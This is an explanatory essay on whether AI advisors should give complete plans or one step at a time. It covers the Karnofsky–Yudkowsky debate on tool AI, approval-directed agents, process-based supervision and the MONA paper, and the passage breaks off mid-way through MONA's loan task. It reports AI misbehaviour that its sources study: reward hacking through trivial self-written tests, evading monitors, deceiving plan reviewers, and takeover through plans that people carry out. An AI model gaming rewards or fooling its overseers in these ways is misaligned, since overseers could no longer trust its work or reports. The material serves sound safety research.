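# Complete plans or one step at a time: how an AI should advise people who act on its advice

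## The two ways of giving advice

An AI system can affect the world indirectly by telling people what to do. A mechanic might ask it why an engine stalls, or a chemist might ask how to make a compound, and each then does the work by hand. The system can give a whole plan before anyone starts, or it can give one step, wait to hear what happened and then give the next. The choice affects what people can check before they act, how much they must read, how fast they can go and how much the system can achieve through them. Writers on AI safety disagree about which form is safer, and some think the difference hardly matters.

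The **advisor** is the AI system that produces the advice but does not itself act on the world. The **executor** is the person or team who carries the advice out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished advising from acting in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Part of the critique circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He imagined two programs that both start by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, given the available data. The "tool" then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well, while the "agent" executes the action. Like the tool, an advisor leaves the action to someone else, as does an **oracle**, an AI system that only answers questions, when someone asks it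 for a plan. Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles because he thought that discussions of oracles assumed a system with goals of its own. The term "advisor" applies whether or not the system has such goals.

### A failing experiment

Suppose a laboratory team wants to copy a stretch of DNA. The usual method, the polymerase chain reaction, combines a DNA sample with an enzyme and with primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where the copying starts. A machine then repeatedly heats and cools the mixture. If the reaction works, the copied DNA shows up as a bright band on a gel, but the team's gel is blank. The fault may lie in the enzyme, the machine, the sample or the primers. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of these is at fault and that every test gives a correct result. The team describes the blank gel to an AI advisor and asks what to do.

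In one design, the advisor returns a document. It begins with a control run that uses the team's enzyme and machine, but with a sample and primers that have worked before.

- If a band appears, the enzyme and the machine are sound, and the team should try its own primers on a sample known to contain the right DNA. A band here means that the team's sample was bad and that it must prepare a new one. A blank gel means that it must replace the primers.
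- If the control run is blank, the team should repeat it with fresh enzyme. A band means that the old enzyme was dead and belongs in the bin. Another blank gel means that the machine needs repair.

In the other design, the advisor tells the team to do only the control run. The team does it, reports a band and asks what to do next. The advisor tells it to run the primer test. The team reports a blank gel, and the advisor tells it to replace the primers. The team would have taken the same steps in the same order with the full document, but here it has never seen the instructions about fresh enzyme or the machine.

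The document is a **complete plan**, which means that the advisor gives it once, before anyone acts, and that it covers the whole task. It is also a **contingency plan** because it specifies what to do after each result the team may observe. Each course of action that the team follows only after particular results is a **branch**. The other design is **step-by-step advice**, in which the advisor names one action, waits for the team to report the result, and then names the next. Each cycle of reporting a result, receiving advice and deciding whether to follow it is a **round trip**. The **plan horizon** is the number of steps the advisor gives before the team must ask again. It is one for step-by-step advice and three for the document, since any path through the document consists of two tests and a repair. Mixed designs have a horizon in between.

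The two designs give different answers to four practical questions.

| | Complete plan | Step-by-step advice |
|---|---|---|
| What does the team see before its first action? | Three tests and four repairs | The control run |
| Who reports results to the advisor? | Nobody: the team reads each gel and picks the branch | The team, after every test |
| When can the team stop? | At any time, though after the start nothing prompts it to | At any time, with a pause built into every round trip |
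| How much must the team read? | Seven instructions | Three instructions |

The reading load in the last row depends on whether the team wants to follow the complete plan or also check it. A team that only follows the plan can skip the branches that do not apply, so it reads little more than a team advised one step at a time. A team that checks the plan must read all seven instructions, and that number can climb quickly as a plan covers more tests. Step-by-step advice is shorter, but a team that wants to judge the second test properly may also need the reasons for it and a record of the first.

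Suppose the gel shows a faint smear, neither a band nor a blank. The document has no branch for a smear, so the team must decide by itself which of the two results it resembles. If the advisor gives one step at a time, the team can describe the smear and the advisor can choose a suitable test. But the advisor then depends on the description, and a careless report can misdirect the whole inquiry. Every report also gives the advisor new information about the team, which it can use, helpfully or harmfully, in its next piece of advice.

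The team has the same power to stop in both designs, because nothing happens unless somebody in the laboratory does it. With the complete plan, the obvious time to refuse is before the first test, when the team can weigh the whole plan. Step-by-step advice gives the team an obvious chance to refuse after every result, but each time it has only one more action to weigh.

### Policies and replanning

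Computer scientists have long had terms for these designs. A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this in section *9.3 Sequential Decisions* with a person who hears a weather forecast and then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. "Bring the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" is a policy because it settles what to do for a sunny, cloudy or rainy forecast before the person hears it. With three forecasts and two choices for each, there are eight such policies.

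A contingency plan is a policy in the form of a tree. Geffner and Bonet make the connection exact in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning* (2013). They start from the *belief state*, the set of situations that are still possible given everything done and observed so far. A policy π assigns an action π(b) to a belief state b. It need not cover every conceivable belief state, only those that can arise from the starting point, b₀, when the executor follows π. In the laboratory:

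- b₀ = {enzyme, machine, sample, primers}, and π(b₀) is the control run.
- A band shrinks the set to {sample, primers}, for which π gives the primer test.
- A blank gel after that leaves {primers}, for which π gives the repair.

The policy solves the problem if every possible path reaches the goal. The team's document meets this test because each of its four paths leads to the right repair, but only under the assumptions made at the start. If both the primers and the sample are bad, the team will replace the primers, repeat the experiment and get another blank gel, with no branch left to follow.

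The team then needs **replanning**, which means making a new plan from the current situation after observing something. Geffner and Bonet distinguish *offline* planners, which work out in advance a response to each situation that may arise, from *online* planners, which work out only the action for the present situation and so alternate between planning and acting. A complete plan comes from offline planning. A step-by-step advisor can plan online and start afresh at every round trip, but it doesn't have to.

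A complete plan does not have to branch. Geffner and Bonet describe *conformant* plans, fixed sequences of actions that reach the goal from every possible starting point without anyone checking a result. The team could replace the enzyme, the sample and the primers, book a different machine and run the experiment again. This would work whichever part was at fault, but it would replace three good parts needlessly, and the team would never learn what had gone wrong. The control run, by contrast, copies DNA the team doesn't need, and its only use is to help them decide what to do next. Poole and Mackworth note that actions taken purely for information are common in sequences of decisions. Such actions make sense only if later steps can depend on the result, which requires either a branch or a round trip.

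### Open and closed loops

Route directions show the difference between following a fixed plan and acting on fresh observations. A driver who prints a list of turns before a journey still has to watch the road to find each junction, but the list stays the same whatever happens. This is **open-loop** control, which Geffner and Bonet define as control in which the action at step *i* depends only on the number *i*. If a bridge on the route has closed, the list is no help. Turn-by-turn navigation is **closed-loop** because the next action depends on what has happened so far. The device tracks the car's position and can calculate a new route from there when the driver misses a turn or traffic builds up ahead.

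Step-by-step advice is closed-loop, but a complete plan can be either open-loop or closed-loop. A plan without branches is open-loop. The laboratory document is closed-loop because what the team does second depends on what it saw first. The printed directions would be closed-loop too if they included a detour in case of a closed bridge. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes the general point that under uncertainty an agent should plan to react, and a plan can contain its reactions in advance. A contingency plan and step-by-step advice differ in when the advisor chooses the reaction. An advisor writing a contingency plan must choose before the result exists, and only for results it foresaw, while one advising step by step can wait for the result.

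The navigation device can also mislead because it announces one turn at a time but has normally calculated a route to the destination before it announces the first. Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool, scores several routes and displays the best, which the user can print or send to a phone's navigation application. The driver can therefore receive the same route all at once or turn by turn. Likewise, an advisor that names only the control run may have worked out the entire tree or planned no further than that run, and the team cannot tell which from the advice alone.

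The comparison makes the laboratory's situation look better than it is in one respect, because a navigation device measures the car's position itself, while the advisor has only the team's reports.

### Carrying out advice and approving actions

Much of the research on people and AI plans concerns a related and common arrangement, in which a software agent carries out its own steps after a person approves them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 of them ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent is running. A programmer who asks such an agent to reorganise an application's login code may have to approve or reject dozens of file changes, commands and calls to other programs.

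The user study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) used an assistant of this kind for everyday tasks. The assistant, which runs on a language model, first writes a step-by-step plan and then turns each step into one action, such as setting an alarm. Users can approve the action, give feedback so that the assistant proposes another, or specify an action themselves. In all three cases, the assistant executes the resulting action.

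Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, isolated the act of approval still further by asking people to decide on an agent's proposed actions without having to carry any out. Each of 80 volunteers considered twelve proposals, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The study measured how many harmful and how many legitimate proposals people approved, how well they understood the proposals, how long they took, how confident they were and how demanding they found the task. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed.

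Studies like these show how people judge plans and steps, but not how well people carry them out. A volunteer who approves a file transfer cannot send the wrong file by accident, whereas a member of the laboratory team can fill the wrong tube, misread the gel or forget to write down a result, and one test may take an afternoon. An approver can also set an action going without reading it, while an executor has to read at least enough to perform it, even without understanding its purpose. The roles can change within a single task. A team that loads the advisor's document into a laboratory robot and starts it has become an approver.

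### Three views

One view is that complete plans are safer, because people can examine the whole plan before acting on any of it. Another is that single steps are safer, because a person can judge each one as it comes. Supporters of this second view often add the condition that developers use **approval-based training** rather than **outcome-based training**. Approval-based training rewards each step by how good a human judge expects it to be, regardless of how things later turn out, while outcome-based training rewards the final result of a series of steps. A third view is that the form of the advice matters little, and that safety depends on other things, such as what the advisor is trying to achieve.

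The disagreement depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is how long a plan must be to cover what might happen, and whether anyone could read a plan of that length. The second is how much human slowness and error limit what an advisor can achieve through the people who carry out its advice. The third is whether people can recognise danger, either in a long document or in a single step that looks harmless.

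## The case for a complete plan that people read before acting

Suppose a company asks an AI advisor how to move its payroll to a new supplier, and the advisor returns a plan of forty instructions. The third gives the supplier's account permission to make payments, so that the company can test the connection. The nineteenth removes the rule that a manager must sign each payment, because the rule would slow the transfer. Both reasons are plausible, and a manager who received the two instructions three weeks apart might well agree to each. An accountant who reads the whole plan can see that after the nineteenth instruction, an outside account could move the company's money without anyone's signature.

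The danger here comes from two steps combined, and a reader has to see both to notice it. A complete plan also lets the reader judge each step by its purpose. For example, permission to make payments is reasonable during a test, and the accountant can check whether a later instruction revokes it.

Nothing happens until the company decides to start, so she can spend a week on the plan and send copies to a lawyer and a security engineer, who will look for different faults. The text stays the same while they read, so the advisor cannot learn what worries them and shape the remaining instructions around those worries. If they find a fault and reject the plan, the company has lost some hours of reading, whereas if it discovers the fault after eighteen steps, it may have half its staff on each payroll system and a strong incentive to press on.

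*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, has a much starker example. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. People who receive the list can reject the first plan. Most harmful plans would be harder to spot, and the debate about tools has largely been about those.

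### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky argued for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), using Google Maps as his model. A user who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and get another, and the software has no aim of its own to advance by tricking the user. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's, could work the same way.

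He had already sketched such a program in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). The program turns the user's request into a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score. It then uses a prediction function f and a fixed body of data D to predict the outcome of each action a in a set A, and selects the action with the best score:

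a* = arg max U(f(a, D)), over all a in A.

The program's last line is report(a*), whereas an agent's would be execute(a*). To report an action, the program breaks it into parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions. The user can then add constraints and run the program again.

One objection was that a program might need more data to make good predictions, and that gathering data is itself a way of acting on the world. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, an excerpt from his critique, Karnofsky replied that the tool would take its data as given and, if more would help, could report what to collect and why. He also expected tools to make other research safer, because people could check what a proposed utility function would recommend before building an agent around it.

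In a joke among the comments there, a user asks a program for peace on earth, and it displays a single line inviting them to press Enter. Two years later, the only sound is crickets. The program leaves the action to a person, as a tool should, but gives that person no way to judge the plan. Karnofsky's design avoids this problem only if the report includes the consequences that would make a user refuse.

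### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He called the proposed system a planning oracle and argued that it would still have to be a powerful search, whatever it did with the result. No program can score every possible action. Even Google Maps does not check all routes, and even a small, fully understood problem like the Rubik's Cube can be hard. Proving that some positions need at least 20 moves took 15 years, and producing an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20 took another 15. A planner for harder problems would need original methods, and its answers would depend on both the utility function and which plans those methods found easily.

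Yudkowsky also worried about the program's report to its users. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If an oracle offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, users might demand plans they can understand. The program would then have to choose its words by their effect on the reader, which creates new ways to go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and ends his life, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring the program on accuracy would not prevent this. Scoring it on good outcomes instead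 could lead it to tell people falsehoods that moved them towards outcomes it rated highly.

Reading a complete plan before acting helps most when the plan is hard to produce but easy to check, and his examples differ in this respect. A short solution to the cube is very hard to find, but anyone can check one by turning the faces. The payroll plan may be similar, since an accountant who could not have written it can still trace who is able to make payments at each stage. Reading helps less with the protein, because a laboratory would have to make and test it, so people would be carrying out part of the plan in order to judge the rest.

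Yudkowsky left open the possibility that human approval helps. He wrote that he had tried to state precisely what people gain when a person has to approve a plan, but had not made much progress.

### Printing a policy

The two men continued their discussion in the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky used AIXI as his test case. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, and Yudkowsky had said it would kill its users and seize control of its own reward signal. Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy and print it in readable form as a complete plan. The program would answer questions about the policy's effects but contain no procedure for carrying the policy out. People would study the printout, adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, and then implement the policy by other means.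 After enough good policies, they might automate more of the process.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not supply a plan that people could read before acting. Its formula scores the signals that the system receives and cannot refer to things in the outside world. It predicts those signals with a huge mixture of programs, which may represent the world in ways that nobody can interpret, and its plans are just sequences of outputs. Even with a better system, someone would have to decide which effects to report, because a program that reported all of them would never finish. Suppose two plans both rescue a grandmother from a burning house, but one destroys her music collection. A program that lacks the information that she values the music may leave the loss out of its report.

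Karnofsky agreed that these difficulties were not trivial, but pointed out that programmers had overcome similar ones. He could not have made sense of Google Maps's internal calculations, but he could see from the route map what would happen if he followed the directions, and why. Yudkowsky offered a harder case, the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its builders also had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations, though he had not checked.

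Other commenters were divided. One argued that a route is easy to explain because programmers decided in advance that a line on a map would be useful. A general planner would have to work out what to show for each new kind of problem, and if its designers defined "useful" badly, it might show whatever got its plan accepted. Another commenter thought AIXI would be easier to inspect than Yudkowsky said. A system trained on all of Wikipedia could print its predictions of future versions of the encyclopedia, which would contain a lot about the effects of a policy. If people could not understand the programs behind a prediction, they could reject those programs and look at the next best.

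Karnofsky's method has a weakness that more readable printouts would not fix. When people adjust the program until a policy looks safe, they select for safe policies, but also for policies with faults that readers are bad at finding.

### A loop around the tool

Tallinn had raised a separate problem in Karnofsky and Tallinn. Even if the tool never acts, someone can write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. He imagined a master program that keeps querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Together, the two programs would be an agent, even though the tool would still only answer queries.

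Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add, though he doubted that a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a well-funded person. He worried more about the people who might use the tool. He thought it would be enormously dangerous in greedy or malicious hands, because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, but safe with a user who meant well and accepted checks from others. Tallinn expected competition to work against such restraint, since rival groups would want their systems to spend less time waiting for a human.

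The case for complete plans assumes that people read a plan before acting on it, so it fails when the loop removes the reader. Whether people keep reading the plans depends on rules and habits, which the advisor's design cannot guarantee.

### What developers built

The 2012 argument came with a forecast that Karnofsky had already given Tallinn in 2011. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, he thought it overwhelmingly likely that the first AGI would be a tool, because nearly all software made predictions and suggestions for people to use. He expected people to wait until they were very confident it was safe before connecting the tool to anything that acts. Tallinn thought there was less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never help to create another kind of AGI.

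*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* disputed the premise about software, arguing that people overestimate how much software waits for their approval because they rarely notice the software that doesn't. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without anyone's permission, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said he usually writes a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors.

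The forecast seemed accurate for a time, since the chatbots that became popular in 2022 and 2023 answered questions and wrote plans, and most could do little else. Developers then connected the same kind of model to web browsers, files and command lines, using a program that carries out the action the model chooses and returns the result. This is essentially Tallinn's loop. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes agents as a further addition to the branch of technology that began with early GPT models, so developers could build agents without abandoning the tools they already had.

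By 2026 such agents were in commercial and public use, so the forecast was wrong about what developers would choose to build. Most of the agents that Wang and colleagues examined ask users to approve individual operations, which suggests that developers released them while still thinking some actions needed a human check. They did not wait for the degree of confidence that Karnofsky had expected. His narrower claim, that a system can be very capable without being an agent, has held up better, since people still use the same models just to answer questions.

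### A higher threshold

A design can be safer even if the market does not produce it by default. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed general systems that state plans without executing them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the idea with an argument that applies even if the system has goals. To cause a disaster through people, a system must produce a plan complicated enough that the people carrying it out do not notice where it leads. A system that acts for itself does not need to do this, so the design raises how intelligent a system must be to cause a disaster.

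Let T(act) be the lowest level of ability at which a system that acts for itself could cause a disaster, and T(plan) the lowest level at which a system that only states plans could. A system that acts for itself could also hire or persuade people to carry out its plans, so it could cause a disaster in any way that a system that only states plans could. T(plan) therefore cannot be lower than T(act), and it may be higher if the people who read and carry out the plans would stop some of the harmful ones.

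This partly explains the benefit that Yudkowsky had struggled to state in 2012, but not how large it is. A comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* had made much the same point that year. The commenter thought people could unknowingly help an AI take over the world by following big, complicated plans they did not really understand. Leaving the action to people would, in the commenter's view, "somewhat" raise the intelligence an AI needed to do this, though by an unclear amount.

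The argument also doesn't prove that the design is safe. A system above T(plan) can, by definition, write a plan that its readers will accept and that ends in disaster, and nobody knows how high T(plan) is. The gap is useful only if systems within it can do work that people want. If curing a disease takes more ability than deceiving the reviewers, people who want the cure will have to use a system that their review can't protect them from. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo and Shah that the danger is mainly in the plan itself, whoever carries it out.

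A harmful plan can also be simple. Around 1930, engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Chemists did not connect them with damage to the ozone layer until 1974. A plan to put them in every refrigerator would have been short and clear, and a panel of experts would have approved it. For readers to miss the harm in a plan, the harm has to depend on something they don't know, but the plan need not be complicated or intended to deceive them.

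### What the plan and its readers must be like

The case for complete plans depends first on whether the advisor can write the plan down before work starts. The advisor can do this for the payroll transfer, where most of the facts are available in advance. Chess is harder, because a complete plan would need a reply to every move the opponent might make. Scientific research is harder still, because the next experiment may depend on results that nobody has thought of.

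People must also be able to follow the plan. If they make a mistake at step twelve, the reviewers' approval may no longer apply to the remaining steps. For example, removing the old payment system is safe once the new one has passed its tests, but doing it earlier would be disastrous. Reading the plan carefully beforehand cannot ensure that people will carry out the steps in the right order weeks later.

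Finally, readers must be able to recognise bad plans, and the more often the advisor produces them, the better readers need to be at it. Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of harmful plans and never reject a good one. If one plan in ten is harmful, then out of 1,000 plans they will approve 900 good ones and 10 harmful ones, so about 1% of the approved plans are harmful. If nine in ten are harmful, they will approve 100 good plans and 90 harmful ones, so nearly half of the approved plans are harmful. Review therefore protects people much better from an advisor that is occasionally wrong than from one that usually is. Real reviewers may catch more or less than 90%, which would need to be tested. They will probably do worst on plans that go furthest beyond their own knowledge, which are often the plans they most need an advisor for.

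## The case for one step at a time, each judged by a person

The company in the payroll example could have asked for one instruction at a time. The advisor might first tell it to copy one employee's record to the new supplier and calculate a month's pay without sending any money. An accountant can understand that instruction in a minute. She compares the result with the employee's last payslip and reports that the pension contribution is missing, and the advisor's next instruction corrects the setting. Under the plan of forty instructions, the fault might have entered every record before anyone saw a payslip, unless the advisor had foreseen it and written a branch for it. The accountant also has more evidence for her later judgements, because by the nineteenth instruction she knows how the first eighteen turned out, while someone who reads the whole plan in advance has to imagine those results.

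She might still accept the third and nineteenth instructions one at a time and not notice that together they let an outside account move money without a signature. Two instructions can form a dangerous pair by accident, or because the advisor gave the earlier one to prepare for the later one. People must still catch the accidental pairs. For the deliberate ones, supporters of single steps argue that if developers have only ever rewarded an instruction for how good a person judged it to be, training has given the advisor no reason to prepare anything the person would not have approved.

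### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a system of this kind in 2014. Most work on AI safety had considered goal-directed machines, which choose actions for the outcomes they expect. Christiano instead described an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In a later essay on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano restated the rule as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), which is how good the human operator would consider a to be, upon reflection.

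Arthur predicts Hugh's rating, so Hugh does not have to be present at every step, and the rating can reflect more thought than he has time for. If Arthur is an advisor, it gives the advice Hugh would most want it to give after thinking the matter over. Karnofsky's planning program, by contrast, scores each action by its predicted outcome. In chess, for example, the planning program looks for the move that wins, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, even if Arthur can see a better one. The quality of Arthur's decisions is therefore limited by whichever of the two is less able.

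Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less harm than they would with a goal-directed machine. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a lazy assistant, and Hugh will probably notice. If programmers give a goal-directed machine a slightly wrong goal, it works against them and has a reason to hide it. Relying on approval also commits people to very little in advance. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of in that situation, which may include consulting Hugh or correcting its own design.

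Hugh's ratings have to express how much worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives. Now suppose that Hugh gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it wastes only a few minutes. The detour's expected rating becomes 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995. That is higher than the 0.99 for driving, so Arthur takes the detour.

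A more serious problem is that Arthur could find an action that Hugh would approve only because of how it is described. Asking about one action at a time leaves less room for this than asking about a long plan, but does not rule it out. Christiano proposed making the overseer more capable as the agent becomes more capable, starting with a person who supervises a weak system and later giving that person AI assistants. Hugh then needs to remain only slightly more capable than the system proposing the actions, and does not need the wisdom to specify a good future for the world.

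### Judging the process instead of the outcome

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, made a related case for supervising how a system works instead of what it achieves. They pointed out that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the deployment plan and were familiar with the parts, although nobody could test the whole telescope there first.

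One of their examples was an AI that advises a business. Developers could train it on the returns from its decisions about trades, product launches and hiring. Or they could train it to recommend decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining them. The second method also works when nobody can measure the outcome in time to reward the AI, such as when a government wants advice on what a vaccine programme will do over thirty years.

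Stuhlmüller and Byun's other argument, about safety, was that any outcome developers can measure is a stand-in for what people want. A sufficiently able system may raise the measure in ways people would hate, such as tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution. They also saw why developers might choose outcomes anyway. Developers who start with steps that people understand can nearly always improve a chosen measure by training the whole system on it, and the steps then gradually lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in research on computer vision and language.

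In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes examined Karnofsky's version of the idea, which came mainly from Christiano. Byrnes imagined an AI asked to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks, prints a step such as "list the technical approaches and what their parts cost", then thinks again and prints another. Nobody can see the thinking that produces each step, so the process is less open than the printed steps make it look. The AI might spend that time planning an escape. Byrnes thought people could only hope that the printed steps would reveal everything that matters.

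After a long exchange with Karnofsky, he concluded that the safety was supposed to come instead from the following procedure. The AI thinks in a closed environment, without access to people or the live internet, and may do so for hours in ways nobody can follow. It then proposes a step. For a small fraction of proposals, auditors halt the work and judge the step before anyone carries it out. Their judgement is used to reinforce or discourage only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step.

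Karnofsky's scheme blocks one route to disaster. Suppose an AI gains a little money or influence by chance, and this helps its project without anyone noticing. Training on outcomes would reinforce the behaviour, and the AI may become bolder and more skilful at it. Karnofsky's scheme gives the AI no credit for anything its proposals bring about, and Byrnes agreed that this solves the problem. The scheme does train the AI to make its proposals look better than they are, but he accepted that this was much less dangerous than training it to gain power.

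His first objection was that the AI might still acquire long-term aims. An auditor cares where a proposal would lead, so to predict the auditor's judgement, the AI must also predict the proposal's consequences. It may come to want some of those consequences for their own sake, and training will strengthen that desire as long as it helps the AI predict the next judgement. In a new situation, the desire could stop matching what the auditor would say, perhaps too late for anyone to correct the AI.

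Byrnes objected more strongly that this approach would limit what an AI could do. If an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature its factory tempers steel, an auditor would need to know a great deal about the project to recognise this as the one useful question among a thousand similar ones. If the AI proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the auditor cannot tell whether it really is unsure. Training therefore rewards requests that look useful to the auditor, whether or not the AI needs the information. Byrnes doubted that such an AI could do anything significant, though he warned that his argument assumed a particular kind of future system and might not apply to language models.

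The objection about missing context is weaker when the person judging the advice also carries it out. The accountant has done the first eighteen steps herself and knows the project about as well as the advisor does. But she judges the advice when she uses it, whereas the ratings that shape the advisor may come from people the developer employed months earlier. Like Byrnes's auditor, those raters lack her knowledge of the project.

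### The objective of MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind formalized the idea and tested it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, presents a method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to get more reward.

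Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, a an action, r the reward, and T the final step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and E stands for the expected value. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π such that

π(sᵢ) = arg max over a of { r(sᵢ, a) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, π(sⱼ)) ] }, with j running from i + 1 to T.

The best action is the one with the highest total of its own reward and everything that follows from it. MONA replaces the sum over later steps with a judgement:

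π(sᵢ) = arg max over a of { rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) }.

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both formulas account for the future. In ordinary reinforcement learning the system learns about the future from what happens later in training, while in MONA it learns only from the overseer's forecast.

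The payroll transfer shows how this changes what an advisor learns. Suppose the developers reward the advisor at the end of a transfer if the company has recorded few errors. Halfway through, the advisor can tell the company to keep sending error messages to the accountant, or to redirect them to a folder that the supplier checks once a month. A judge rates the first instruction slightly higher, but the second leads to fewer recorded errors by the deadline. The table uses invented numbers and a discount of 1.

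| Instruction | Judge's rating | Later reward | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send errors to the accountant | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Send errors to the monthly folder | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training teaches the advisor to recommend the folder, while MONA teaches it to keep the accountant informed. Both advisors give the same accountant one instruction at a time on the same screen, so she cannot tell from the form of the advice how her advisor was trained. Having someone rate every step is not enough either. The same judge gave the same ratings in both cases, but in ordinary training a later gain can outweigh a rating.

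Farquhar and colleagues call the folder trick a *multi-step reward hack*. The system earns a high reward by following a strategy that people do not want and that needs at least two steps to work. Such hacks are hard to detect because an early step can spoil the evidence that people later use to judge the result. If the judge had mistakenly given the folder 0.9, the system would have learned to give that advice under MONA too. That would be a *single-step* hack, which MONA does not prevent.

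The same paper states the difference as a theorem about incentives. In a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects, a system has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its choice. In ordinary training, paths run from the action aᵢ through sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁ and every later situation to every later reward, so the system has an incentive to control them all. In MONA, the only paths run through sᵢ to rᴵ and rᴬ, so the system has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence the overseer's present opinion.

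All this depends on the overseer not basing an action's rating on what happened after it. People may still look at results. When the accountant sees that the pension contribution is missing, she takes the fault into account when she judges the next instruction. But the developers must not go back and raise an earlier instruction's score because things turned out well. If judges learn over time which kinds of advice tend to produce good results, their ratings will gradually come to reflect some information about outcomes, and may then reward advice that only makes results look good.

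### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial tasks that each allowed a multi-step hack. In two of the tasks the agent was a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in the third it was a simple program on a grid. In the language-model tasks, both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards for later steps counted towards earlier ones.

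In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a small problem and then writes a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but ignores how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the fraction of those tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The model can therefore make its second task easier by writing tests that are easy to pass.

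After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was doing this consistently. When asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Later in training, its programs returned a fixed answer. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agent earned more of the reward measured in training, but the MONA agent scored higher on separate tests that neither agent had written.

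The ordinary agent's tests had started to narrow before the training curves clearly showed a hack. In a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of words, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. Someone checking each test for correctness would have found little wrong.

The hack is better hidden in the loan task. The model receives an invented loan application and writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. A monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, reads the summary and subtracts up to 1 for any reference to nationality. The decision scores +1 if it matches the "correct" answer and −1 otherwise.

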